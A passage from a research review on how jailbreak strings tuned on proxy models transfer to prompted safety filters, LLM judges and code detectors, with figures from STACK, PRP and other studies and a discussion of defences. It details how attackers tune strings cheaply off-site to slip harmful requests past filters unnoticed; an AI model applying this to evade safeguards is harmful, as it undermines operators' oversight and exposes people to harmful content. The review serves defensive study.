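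Angell and colleagues then made the models in three pairs more similar by training one to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, J rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the average number of shared neighbours per prompt rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. In all three pairs, attacks that worked on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it imitated, whether the attacks were ready-made or tuned on the imitator. This is good evidence that similarity helps cause transfer.

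However, all of these were chat models, and an attack counted as successful if it got a harmful answer. Outsiders can usually see only whether a safety filter blocked a text, so an imitator has far less to learn from than with full answers. Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters as a defence, partly because developers can update them without changing the chat model.

### Why similar failure rates can mislead

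Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) show in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that two filters can fail on the same harmful requests without sharing a weakness. They tested seven safeguards on the chat model Vicuna-7B, including a trained filter, two probes and simple text statistics. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran a separate attack against every safeguard and recorded which attacks succeeded.

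For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the trained filter, the correlation between successes ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of a large shared weakness, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the chat model twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than the experiment could reliably detect. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and by one estimate this explained 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

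Two filters can also fail on the same request when each is given an entirely different text. Writing a prompt in natural language may get it past a filter that looks for unlikely word sequences, but doesn't help it pass a filter that judges meaning. To measure transfer, researchers have to take the finished text of an attack on one filter and try it on another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did this too, and four of the seven safeguards affected almost none of the attack prompts. But most of the safeguards hardly stopped this kind of attack in the first place. The trained filter blocked 96% of the natural-sounding attack prompts, and an attack that took its verdicts into account succeeded only 3% of the time. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. A low success rate for one attack therefore doesn't show that a filter can withstand others.

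### Early evidence from PRP

*PRP*, released in February 2024, includes an early test of transfer between prompted safety filters. Mangaokar and colleagues tuned attack strings on four small open models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, then used them against output filters made from GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B. The attacker had no access to these filters. Because an output filter reads the chat model's answer, the attacker also had to make the chat model include the string in that answer.

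The table shows attack success rates for persuasively rephrased requests, first without the tuned string and then with it.

| Chat model | No filter | GPT-3.5 filter | Gemini Pro filter | Llama 2 70B filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66% | 0% → 80% | 50% → 74% | 56% → 78% |
| Vicuna-33B | 88% | 12% → 88% | 56% → 80% | 64% → 80% |
| Guanaco-13B | 84% | 4% → 84% | 46% → 78% | 50% → 76% |

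GPT-3.5 was by far the best filter against rephrasing alone, but with the string added it did no better than the others. How well a filter resists untuned attacks can therefore be a poor guide to how well it resists attacks tuned on another filter.

Mangaokar and colleagues also tested three chat models with little resistance to harmful requests, using requests that had not been rephrased. The transferred strings raised the attack success rate from 4–19% to 53–85%, depending on the chat model and the filter.

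Tuning strings on a proxy instead of the Llama 2 70B filter itself reduced the attack's success rate moderately in one set of tests and barely in the other. With these three chat models, strings tuned using the target filter's own scores succeeded 84% of the time on average, and transferred strings succeeded 60% of the time. With the three chat models in the table, the averages were 80% and 78%.

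But the attack changed the chat model's behaviour as well as the filter's verdict. Without a filter, Llama 2 70B answered 66% of the rephrased requests. With the GPT-3.5 filter and the added string, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. A filter can only remove answers, so the increase above 66% must come from the chat model. Mangaokar and colleagues point to the example exchanges that the attack adds to the prompt, which can make a model more willing to answer.

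The definition of success was also broad. An answer counted if it got past the filter and contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as an apology. A vague or irrelevant answer could qualify, so some of the apparent filter failures may have been harmless answers that the filter was right to let through. This seems unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 80%, but the true rate at which harmful answers passed could be well below the reported one.

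The filters were also simple, using the short zero-shot prompt from *LLM Self Defense* without calibration on harmless texts. The researchers describe no separate prompt for the proxies, so the strings probably had to work on a new model but not with a new prompt. *PRP* is good evidence that tuned strings can carry over from small models to larger ones, but it does not show whether they also carry over to a filter with more careful instructions and labelled examples.

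### The transfer experiment in STACK

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the target filter was stronger than the proxy and used a different prompt. The proxy system used Qwen3 with a simple zero-shot prompt for its input and output filters. The target system used Gemma 2 with the longer few-shot prompt. This combination had been the strongest of their six filters against ready-made attacks.

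They tuned one string on the proxy's input filter and another on its output filter, and the attacker could see the proxy's scores. The harmful texts used for tuning and for the final test came from different datasets. The finished attack combined the two strings with persuasive rephrasing to get the chat model to answer, again with up to 40 attempts per request.

The attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests, while persuasive rephrasing alone succeeded on none, so the strings tuned on the proxy must have caused the increase.

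The table compares this attack with the one that McKenzie and colleagues tuned directly on the target system.

| | Tuned on the proxy | Tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Filters used for tuning | Qwen3, zero-shot prompt | Gemma 2, few-shot prompt |
| What the attacker saw while tuning | The filters' scores | Whether a request was blocked, and at which stage |
| Tuning runs | 20 | 80 |
| Computing time | 15 GPU-hours | 507 GPU-hours |
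| Approximate cost | $30 | $1,000 |
| Success on ClearHarm | 33% | 71% |

Tuning on the proxy took about a thirty-fourth of the computing time, partly because McKenzie and colleagues made a quarter as many runs and partly because each run took about an eighth as much. The proxy's prompt was shorter, its scores were more informative than a plain block, and the output filter could be tuned without generating new responses from the chat model. Neither total includes the trial runs used to find good settings, which McKenzie and colleagues say cost a considerable amount. Still, almost anyone could afford even several times $30.

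McKenzie and colleagues also say that transfer would be harder for a company to detect, because it needs only the 40 attempts per request. This supports the main claim in the case for transfer, that an attacker can do most of the work where the company can't see it.

### What the 33% measures

The 33% is the success rate of the whole attack, so it does not measure how often the strings got past the filters. To count as a success, an attack also had to get an answer from the chat model that earned full marks from the grader, a much stricter test than the one in *PRP*.

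In the directly tuned attack, the unguarded chat model was less likely to give a useful harmful answer with added strings than with rephrasing alone. If the transferred strings had a similar effect, they may have got past the filters on more than 33% of the requests. The loose 15% limit on false positives also favoured the defender, as in the other *STACK* tests.

On the other hand, the 33% counts a request as a success if any of its 40 attempts worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

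1 − (1 − p)^40 = 0.33

which gives a value for p of about 1%. The same calculation for the 71% gives about 3%. In reality, some requests are easier than others, so the average success rate per attempt could be higher than 1%, though it can't be above 33%. Most attempts must therefore have failed, and a company that looked for repeated failures from one account might still notice the attack.

How McKenzie and colleagues chose the strings matters more for the argument about transfer. They made ten tuning runs for each of the two filters, then picked the best strings by testing them on the target's separate components. An attacker who could only send requests to the complete system couldn't do this. They did it to save time, and point out that an attacker could instead try pairs of strings on the whole system. But there are 100 possible pairs, so counting only the 40 attempts per request would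 understate how much contact with the target this testing would take.

The 33% therefore comes from strings already known to work well on the target. A string chosen only because it worked well on the proxy would probably do worse. The 71% for direct tuning was likewise the best of four results.

The two attacks differed in tuning data, the information available to the attacker and the number of runs, so the difference between 71% and 33% cannot be attributed to transfer alone. To measure the loss from transfer, researchers would need to tune strings in the same way on both systems and then test all of them on the target.

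The experiment also changed both the model, to Gemma 2, and the prompt, to a few-shot one. The attack still worked, so neither change was enough to stop it, even combined with the other. But McKenzie and colleagues did not test Gemma 2 with the zero-shot prompt, so the few-shot prompt could have blocked many transferred attacks or none. If Gemma 2 had let through 60% with the zero-shot prompt, instead of the 33% it let through with the few-shot prompt, the few-shot prompt would look valuable, but if the rate had been 33% with both, it would have added nothing against this attack.

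McKenzie and colleagues say that the transferred attack reached 33% "zero-shot", meaning that they had not tuned it on the target system. The term does not refer here to the number of examples in a filter's prompt.

McKenzie and colleagues could not get effective transfer when the output filter read the tuned string before the harmful part of the response. Putting the string at the end may not work against a filter that checks a response while the chat model is writing it, as Anthropic's trained filters do, because the filter sees the harmful content first and may already have stopped the response. McKenzie and colleagues therefore expect their transferred attack to fail against filters of this kind, but they didn't test one. Their failure to transfer one kind of string also doesn't prove that no string would transfer when placed before the harmful part.

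The experiment shows that transfer to a stronger filter is possible, but not how often it succeeds. McKenzie and colleagues call their result initial evidence and leave a fuller investigation to later work. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the same filters.

### How much transfer varies among other judges

Studies of language-model judges, which grade text, give some idea of how widely transfer rates can vary. Like prompted filters, these judges are general models that give a verdict or score based on a prompt describing what to look for. But most of them judge quality or correctness instead of harm.

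Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, tuned short phrases to raise the scores that FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, gave to summaries and chatbot replies. One four-word phrase raised the model's average score for chatbot replies from 2.9 to 4.6 out of 5. They then tried the phrases on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 without further tuning.

The phrases worked very well on all the models when the judges rated how well a reply continued a conversation, but less well on the more powerful models when the judges rated overall quality. They had mixed success with summaries. Raina and colleagues suspect that some phrases fitted the proxy too closely to work on other models.

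Raina and colleagues also found that judges were much easier to fool when scoring one text at a time than when comparing two. A safety filter normally scores one text at a time, which is the more vulnerable design. All the judges had zero-shot prompts. Raina and colleagues suggest that few-shot prompts might make the attacks less effective, but did not test this.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report that attacks on prompted judges transferred between different architectures 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. Smaller models were more vulnerable, with attacks on Gemma-3-4B, for example, succeeding 65.9% of the time on average. If smaller filters are generally weaker, an attack's success on a small proxy is little evidence by itself that it will succeed on a large target.

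*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on judges, describes research in which strings tuned using one model's weights did not work on other models. Another kind of attack carried over better. The models had to recognise harmful content, which is much closer to safety filtering than grading summaries is, so the result counts against any claim that tuned strings generally transfer. It doesn't contradict the *STACK* result, because the *STACK* strings were tuned from scores alone.

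Some weaknesses are widespread among models but may not affect safety filters. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that trivial inputs with no real answer could cause many judges to mark a response as correct. According to the review, the error rate reached 80% to 90% on models from several companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 4. The suggested cause is that the judges tend to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the response. A safety filter has no problem to solve, so it may not share this weakness even if it uses the same model.

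Weaknesses can also be concentrated in certain model families. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) added short tuned strings to wrong answers and counted how often at least one string made a judge accept the answer. Two judges built from Llama models accepted 27.5% and 58.1% of the wrong answers, while judges built from Qwen and Gemma models accepted between 0% and 23%. The researchers used a separate set of strings for each judge, so these figures do not measure transfer. But they suggest that the argument from shared weaknesses has limits, since an attacker who practises on a Llama filter may learn to exploit a weakness that is much smaller in a Gemma filter.

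## Whether a different prompt or a different model stops an attack carrying over

An attacker's search keeps any change that lowers the proxy's score, including changes that exploit quirks no other model has. If most tuned strings depend on such quirks, a filter that is no harder to fool than the proxy can still protect an operator, as long as it differs enough from the proxy.

Suppose the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is +2 for a harmful text on both the proxy and the target, and both filters block the text when this gap is −3 or above. The attacker finds a string that lowers the proxy's gap by 9, to −7. If 6 of those 9 points come from quirks of the proxy that the target lacks, the string lowers the target's gap by only 3, to −1, and the target still blocks the text. If only 2 points come from such quirks, the target's gap falls by 7, to −5, and the text gets through. How well a different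 model or prompt protects the target depends on how much it reduces the part of the string's effect that the two filters share.

### Changing the model

Attacks that alter images show the clearest failure to carry over. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to ordinary photos so that trained filters would block harmless requests containing the photos. They tuned the changes using the weights of one filter at a time. The attack succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on the filter it was tuned on, but 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the three others.

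Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the filters' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers a language model can process. Their attack targeted one encoder directly, so it was unlikely to work on another, but text filters have no vision encoder. An attacker can also adjust every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but can change a text only by whole tokens, which leaves less room to exploit one model's oddities. The attack also made filters block harmless content, whereas an attacker with a harmful request wants the filter to let it through. Prompted text filters may therefore get far less protection from a change of model than the image filters in this study did.

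*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* also found low transfer rates, in this case between text filters. The 2025 study used the weights of four small toxicity classifiers to tune attack texts, then tried those texts on Llama Guard 2. The attack transferred 1.8% to 3.1% of the time on a dataset of rude and offensive comments and 8% to 15% of the time on a dataset of hate speech.

These rates make Llama Guard 2 look more resistant than it was. A transfer counted only if Llama Guard had classified the original text correctly, but the denominator also includes texts it had already misclassified. It flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in the first dataset, because its policy doesn't cover most rudeness, so the attack had few correct classifications to reverse. For the toxic texts in the second dataset, which its policy does cover, the transfer rate was 31% to 42%.

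*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports much more transfer. Harmful requests tuned on a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, and not on any filter, got past four filters (Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two OpenAI moderation tools) about 82% of the time on average. Some of these requests might have got through even without tuning, since both Llama Guard models also let through most of the untuned, persuasively rephrased weapons requests in *STACK*.

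The most detailed evidence comes from tests of models that look for security flaws in code. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tuned strings on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, using its weights and ten sample functions. They added the strings to flawed functions through five kinds of edit designed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable. They then gave the edited functions to six other models.

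The table shows how often at least one of the five edits made a model miss a flaw it had previously detected.

| Model | Harmless code flagged | Strings tuned on Qwen 14B | Strings tuned on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CodeAstra | 70% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| StarCoder2-15B | not given | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99.4% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 87.0% | not given |
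| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 44.0% | not given |

On the three models with both results, tuning on a different model reduced an attacker's success rate by at most 5 percentage points when the attacker could try all five edits. Only GPT-5-mini resisted more than half the time. It flagged code readily, which may have helped, although CodeAstra flagged even more harmless code and still missed 95% of the flaws. The false-positive rates differ so much that calibration might change how the models rank.

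The results for single edits vary far more. Renaming a variable fooled Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 27% of the time with a string tuned on its 14-billion-parameter relative, and 93% with a string tuned on the 32-billion model itself. On CodeAstra, the rates were 5% and 85%. Using a different model would therefore have protected the operator well against renaming, but another kind of edit fooled CodeAstra more often with the transferred string (43%) than with the directly tuned one (17%). Sun and colleagues suspect that the direct search got stuck, so a filter that resists direct tuning may still be fooled by a string tuned on another model.

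Like prompted safety filters, code detectors use a general model to read a text and give a verdict. But attacking a code detector is easier, because the added text only has to change the verdict. A string sent to a chatbot must also leave the request clear enough for the chat model to answer.

Attacks can transfer even between very different kinds of model. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested language models that sort network traffic into malicious and harmless, using three conventional classifiers of different designs as proxies. Attacks tuned on a simple linear classifier succeeded against the language models 50.5% of the time on average, and those tuned on a set of decision trees 50.1%. A traffic record is a fixed set of measurements, so any accurate classifier probably has to rely on much the same ones, whereas text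 gives filters more ways to differ.

### Changing only the prompt

A new prompt costs much less than a new model, and an operator can keep it private. Sun and colleagues tested how much changing the prompt helps by tuning strings under one prompt and reusing them unchanged under another. The original prompt asked for a verdict and the name of the vulnerable variable in a fixed format, while the new one was a single short question about whether the code was vulnerable. Under the new prompt, the two kinds of edit they tried still succeeded 97.2% and 99.7% of the time.

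If the strings had depended on the wording of the original prompt, these rates should have been much lower. The high rates suggest that the strings exploit something in the model's weights, which a new prompt doesn't change.

However, this doesn't prove that a new prompt gives a safety filter little protection. Sun and colleagues don't name the model they tested, and they tried only their most successful edits, which may have been stronger than necessary. If lowering the gap by 6 is enough, a string that lowers it by 15 could lose half its effect under a new prompt and still succeed every time, while a weaker string might fail.

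The two prompts used by Sun and colleagues asked for essentially the same judgement, and neither contained labelled examples. The two prompts in *STACK* differ far more. Sun and colleagues also went from a more detailed prompt to a simpler one, while the attack in *STACK* had to carry over from a simpler prompt to a more detailed one.

The image study shows roughly how much the surrounding text can matter when the model stays the same. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, the altered photographs succeeded 98.9% of the time with the user requests they were tuned on and 82.8% of the time with new, realistic ones. An earlier attack method, which depended more on the tuning requests, fell from 96.5% to 68.7%. These drops are much smaller than the drop from changing the model. But Shi and colleagues changed the user's words, not the filter's instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

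Keeping a filter's safety question secret also did little to stop Kanwat's attack, though that attack imitated the prompt's layout instead of using a tuned string. A private prompt therefore gave operators little protection in the two closest tests.

### Why some attacks carry over

One explanation for transfer is that models represent text in similar ways, so a string that changes one model's representation of a request also changes another's. Angell and colleagues found support for this: attacks transferred more often after they made chat models more similar. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found more mixed evidence. They tuned strings on each of 20 chat models and tested them on the others, using 100 harmful requests for each pair.

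Among models of the same family, attacks transferred more between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A rank correlation of 1 means that ranking the pairs by similarity and by transfer gives the same order. The figure excludes one model that didn't fit the pattern, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.78. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so attacks tended to transfer somewhat less between more similar models. Similarity therefore explains little when an attacker practises on another company's model, which is the case that matters most to an operator.

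The target's vulnerability mattered more than which model the attacker used for tuning. Between 60% and 82% of the attacks worked on NeuralChat, whichever model they had been tuned on. At most 1% worked on Llama 3, even when they had been tuned on Llama 3 itself. A low transfer rate can therefore arise because the target is hard to attack in general, rather than because it differs from the proxy.

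Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. Attacks tuned on other models then succeeded about 1% of the time on Mistral 7B, down from 36%. The training also taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which may have been enough to stop the attacks by itself. When the researchers removed the part of the training that pushed the representations apart, transfer still fell to zero, although the model refused many more harmless requests. The drop from 36% may therefore not be strong evidence that shared representations cause transfer.

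Shared training data is a second explanation, and it may also explain the first. Wertheizer and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zeyu Michael Li and others in which overlap in training data increased both similarity and transfer. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an automatically learned attack on AI agents that succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1, a model it was not tuned on, but failed badly against some other model families. The paper suggests that the models the attack worked on may have had similar safety training data, while other developers' safeguards have different gaps. The paper did not test this by changing the training data.

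The third explanation, overfitting, accounts for the failures to transfer. Tuning fits a string more closely to the proxy, but past some point, further tuning may only exploit the proxy's oddities. If so, heavily tuned strings should transfer worse than lightly tuned ones.

In one experiment, Wertheizer and colleagues took 15 strings, each tuned for one harmful request, and tried them on 29 other requests to Mistral 7B. Strings that had come less close to their tuning goal succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those that had come closer. But the strings came from five models and various requests, so the difference may have another cause.

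A second experiment controlled the amount of tuning directly and found the opposite. Strings tuned for 10 steps worked on other requests 30% of the time, and those tuned for 500 steps worked 36% of the time. With ten original requests and eight new ones, the difference is about five successes in 80, which could easily be chance. Both experiments measured whether strings got a chat model to answer new requests, so they didn't test whether strings work on new models or get past a filter.

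Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tuned attacks on three large chat models and tested how well they transferred to six small ones as tuning went on. With one attack method, transfer stayed roughly level. With another, it fluctuated and rose for some pairs of models. Neither showed the steady decline expected from overfitting. However, the small models may have had so little safety training that they would have answered many of the harmful requests anyway. The study can't rule this out because it compared the attacks with harmless prompts, not with the same harmful requests in plain form.

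No single explanation fits the results from the code detectors. With the same proxy and with CodeAstra as the target, one kind of edit transferred 5% of the time and another 79%. Only some attacks exploit what the two models have in common, so an operator can't work out how much protection a filter gives just by measuring how closely it resembles the likely proxies.

### Testing the model and the prompt separately

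The transfer experiment in *STACK* changed the model and the prompt together, and the code study did not test every combination of the two changes. Researchers could separate their effects by tuning attack strings on one proxy, such as Qwen3 with a zero-shot prompt, and then trying the same strings on both Qwen3 and Gemma 2, each with the zero-shot and the few-shot prompt.

They would calibrate all four filters to block the same share of harmless texts, perhaps 1%. They would then take harmful texts that all four filters block, add the strings, and count how many get past each filter. In *STACK*, the chat model's answers affected the result, and scoring at the filter prevents this. Using texts that all four filters block avoids the problem in the Llama Guard 2 study, where many texts were already misclassified before the attack.

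The invented results below show the share of blocked texts that get through once the string is added, in three possible outcomes.

| Target filter | Only the prompt matters much | Only the model matters much | Either change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Same model, new prompt | 35% | 85% | 35% |
| New model, same prompt | 85% | 35% | 35% |
| New model, new prompt | 30% | 30% | 30% |

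All three cases have the same last row, which is the only combination that *STACK* tested, but their middle rows differ. In the first case, a new prompt removes 55 points and a new model only 5, so the operator should write a better prompt and keep the model. In the second, the operator should change the model. In the third, either change alone gives nearly all the protection, so the operator can choose the cheaper one.

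The researchers would also need to tune strings directly on each of the four targets. If direct tuning gets only 35% of texts past Gemma 2 with the few-shot prompt, a transfer rate of 30% means the attacker loses very little by practising on Qwen3. If direct tuning reaches 90%, the same 30% means the difference between the filters gives a lot of protection. The researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, with Gemma 2 as the proxy, in case one model is easier to fool.

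Each target should be tested with many strings as well as many harmful texts, because results vary between tuning runs. When Sun and colleagues repeated one direct attack on Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of sample functions, its success rate averaged 31% and varied by about 11 points. Researchers should choose the strings by their results on the proxy alone, whereas *STACK* used results on the target.

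### Defences against transfer

McKenzie and colleagues recommend four defences. An operator can fine-tune the filter on private data, build it from a non-public model, avoid releasing closely related models, and make all refusals look alike so that attackers can't tell which component blocked them. The researchers tested none of these defences, so the evidence for each comes from related experiments.

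Fine-tuning on private data would give up much of the convenience of a prompted filter, and it may not help. CodeAstra is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to find flaws in code, yet strings tuned on a Qwen model defeated it 95% of the time. Among the chat models that Wertheizer and colleagues tested, fine-tuning seems to have made attacks carry over more in some cases and less in others. Attacks succeeded 60% to 82% of the time on NeuralChat and 8% to 19% of the time on Hermes-2, though both belong to the Mistral family. The content of the training data probably matters more than its secrecy. An operator would need to measure transfer after fine-tuning to know whether it has fallen.

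A non-public base model prevents an attacker from tuning on an exact copy, but attacks can still carry over. In the code study, strings from a 14-billion-parameter open model defeated GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, 87% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5-mini. *PRP* had already found the same kind of weakness in GPT-3.5. Sun and colleagues tested whether a stronger proxy would defeat GPT-5-mini more often, but the success rate of renaming rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. GPT-5-mini may therefore be harder to fool for reasons other than the secrecy of its weights.

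The advice against releasing close relatives of a filter would also rule out public moderation tools built on it, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open version of an internal tool. The code study only partly supports this advice. With the renaming edit, the smallest Qwen models were poor proxies for the 32-billion-parameter version. Strings tuned on the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion models fooled it 6% to 7% of the time, compared with 27% for strings from the 14-billion model. But the strings from the 14-billion model did slightly better on two unrelated models, GPT-4o (31%) and Llama 3.1 8B (35%), than on the 32-billion Qwen model. Holding back a relative would also deprive other developers of a useful filter.

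Even when a filter's weights and prompt are secret, an attacker may be able to build a similar model. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes imitation filters trained to copy the decisions of the safeguards on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The researchers trained an imitation on one kind of attack and tested it on another, then swapped the two. For ChatGPT, the imitation scored 0.96 one way and 0.88 the other. The score is the probability that the imitation rates a randomly chosen blocked text above a randomly chosen permitted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping weights and prompts secret therefore hides less about a filter than it seems to. But an imitation that predicts a filter's decisions on existing texts may not share its weakness to tuned strings, and collecting those decisions means sending many suspicious requests, which the company could notice.

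Making refusals look alike mainly protects against attackers who tune their attacks on the target system. When McKenzie and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025, Claude's interface showed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could work it out for GPT-5 from its behaviour over several requests. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses the researchers reported. McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the chat model write the refusal even when a filter blocked the request, and running every request through all the stages so that the response time doesn't show which one blocked it. Running all the stages uses extra computing power on blocked requests, and hiding the source of a block gives users blocked by mistake less chance of finding out why.

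Uniform refusals, which don't show which filter blocked a request, only make it harder for an attacker using transfer to choose among finished strings. The attacker may have to try strings in pairs instead of testing those for each filter more or less separately. The extra attempts help a company that watches for repeated failures, but they don't stop the attack by themselves, and attacks such as *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* don't need a proxy.

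Cai and colleagues tested a different defence, which uses transfer to detect attacks. Before the main chat model sees a request, a small model drafts several answers and a trained filter checks them. If an attack tuned on the main model also works on the small one, it produces harmful drafts that the filter can detect. The defence reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for one attack method but only 8% for another, compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the request alone. It accepted 98% of harmless requests. Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to fool the main model without also affecting the small one, but they did not test such an attack.
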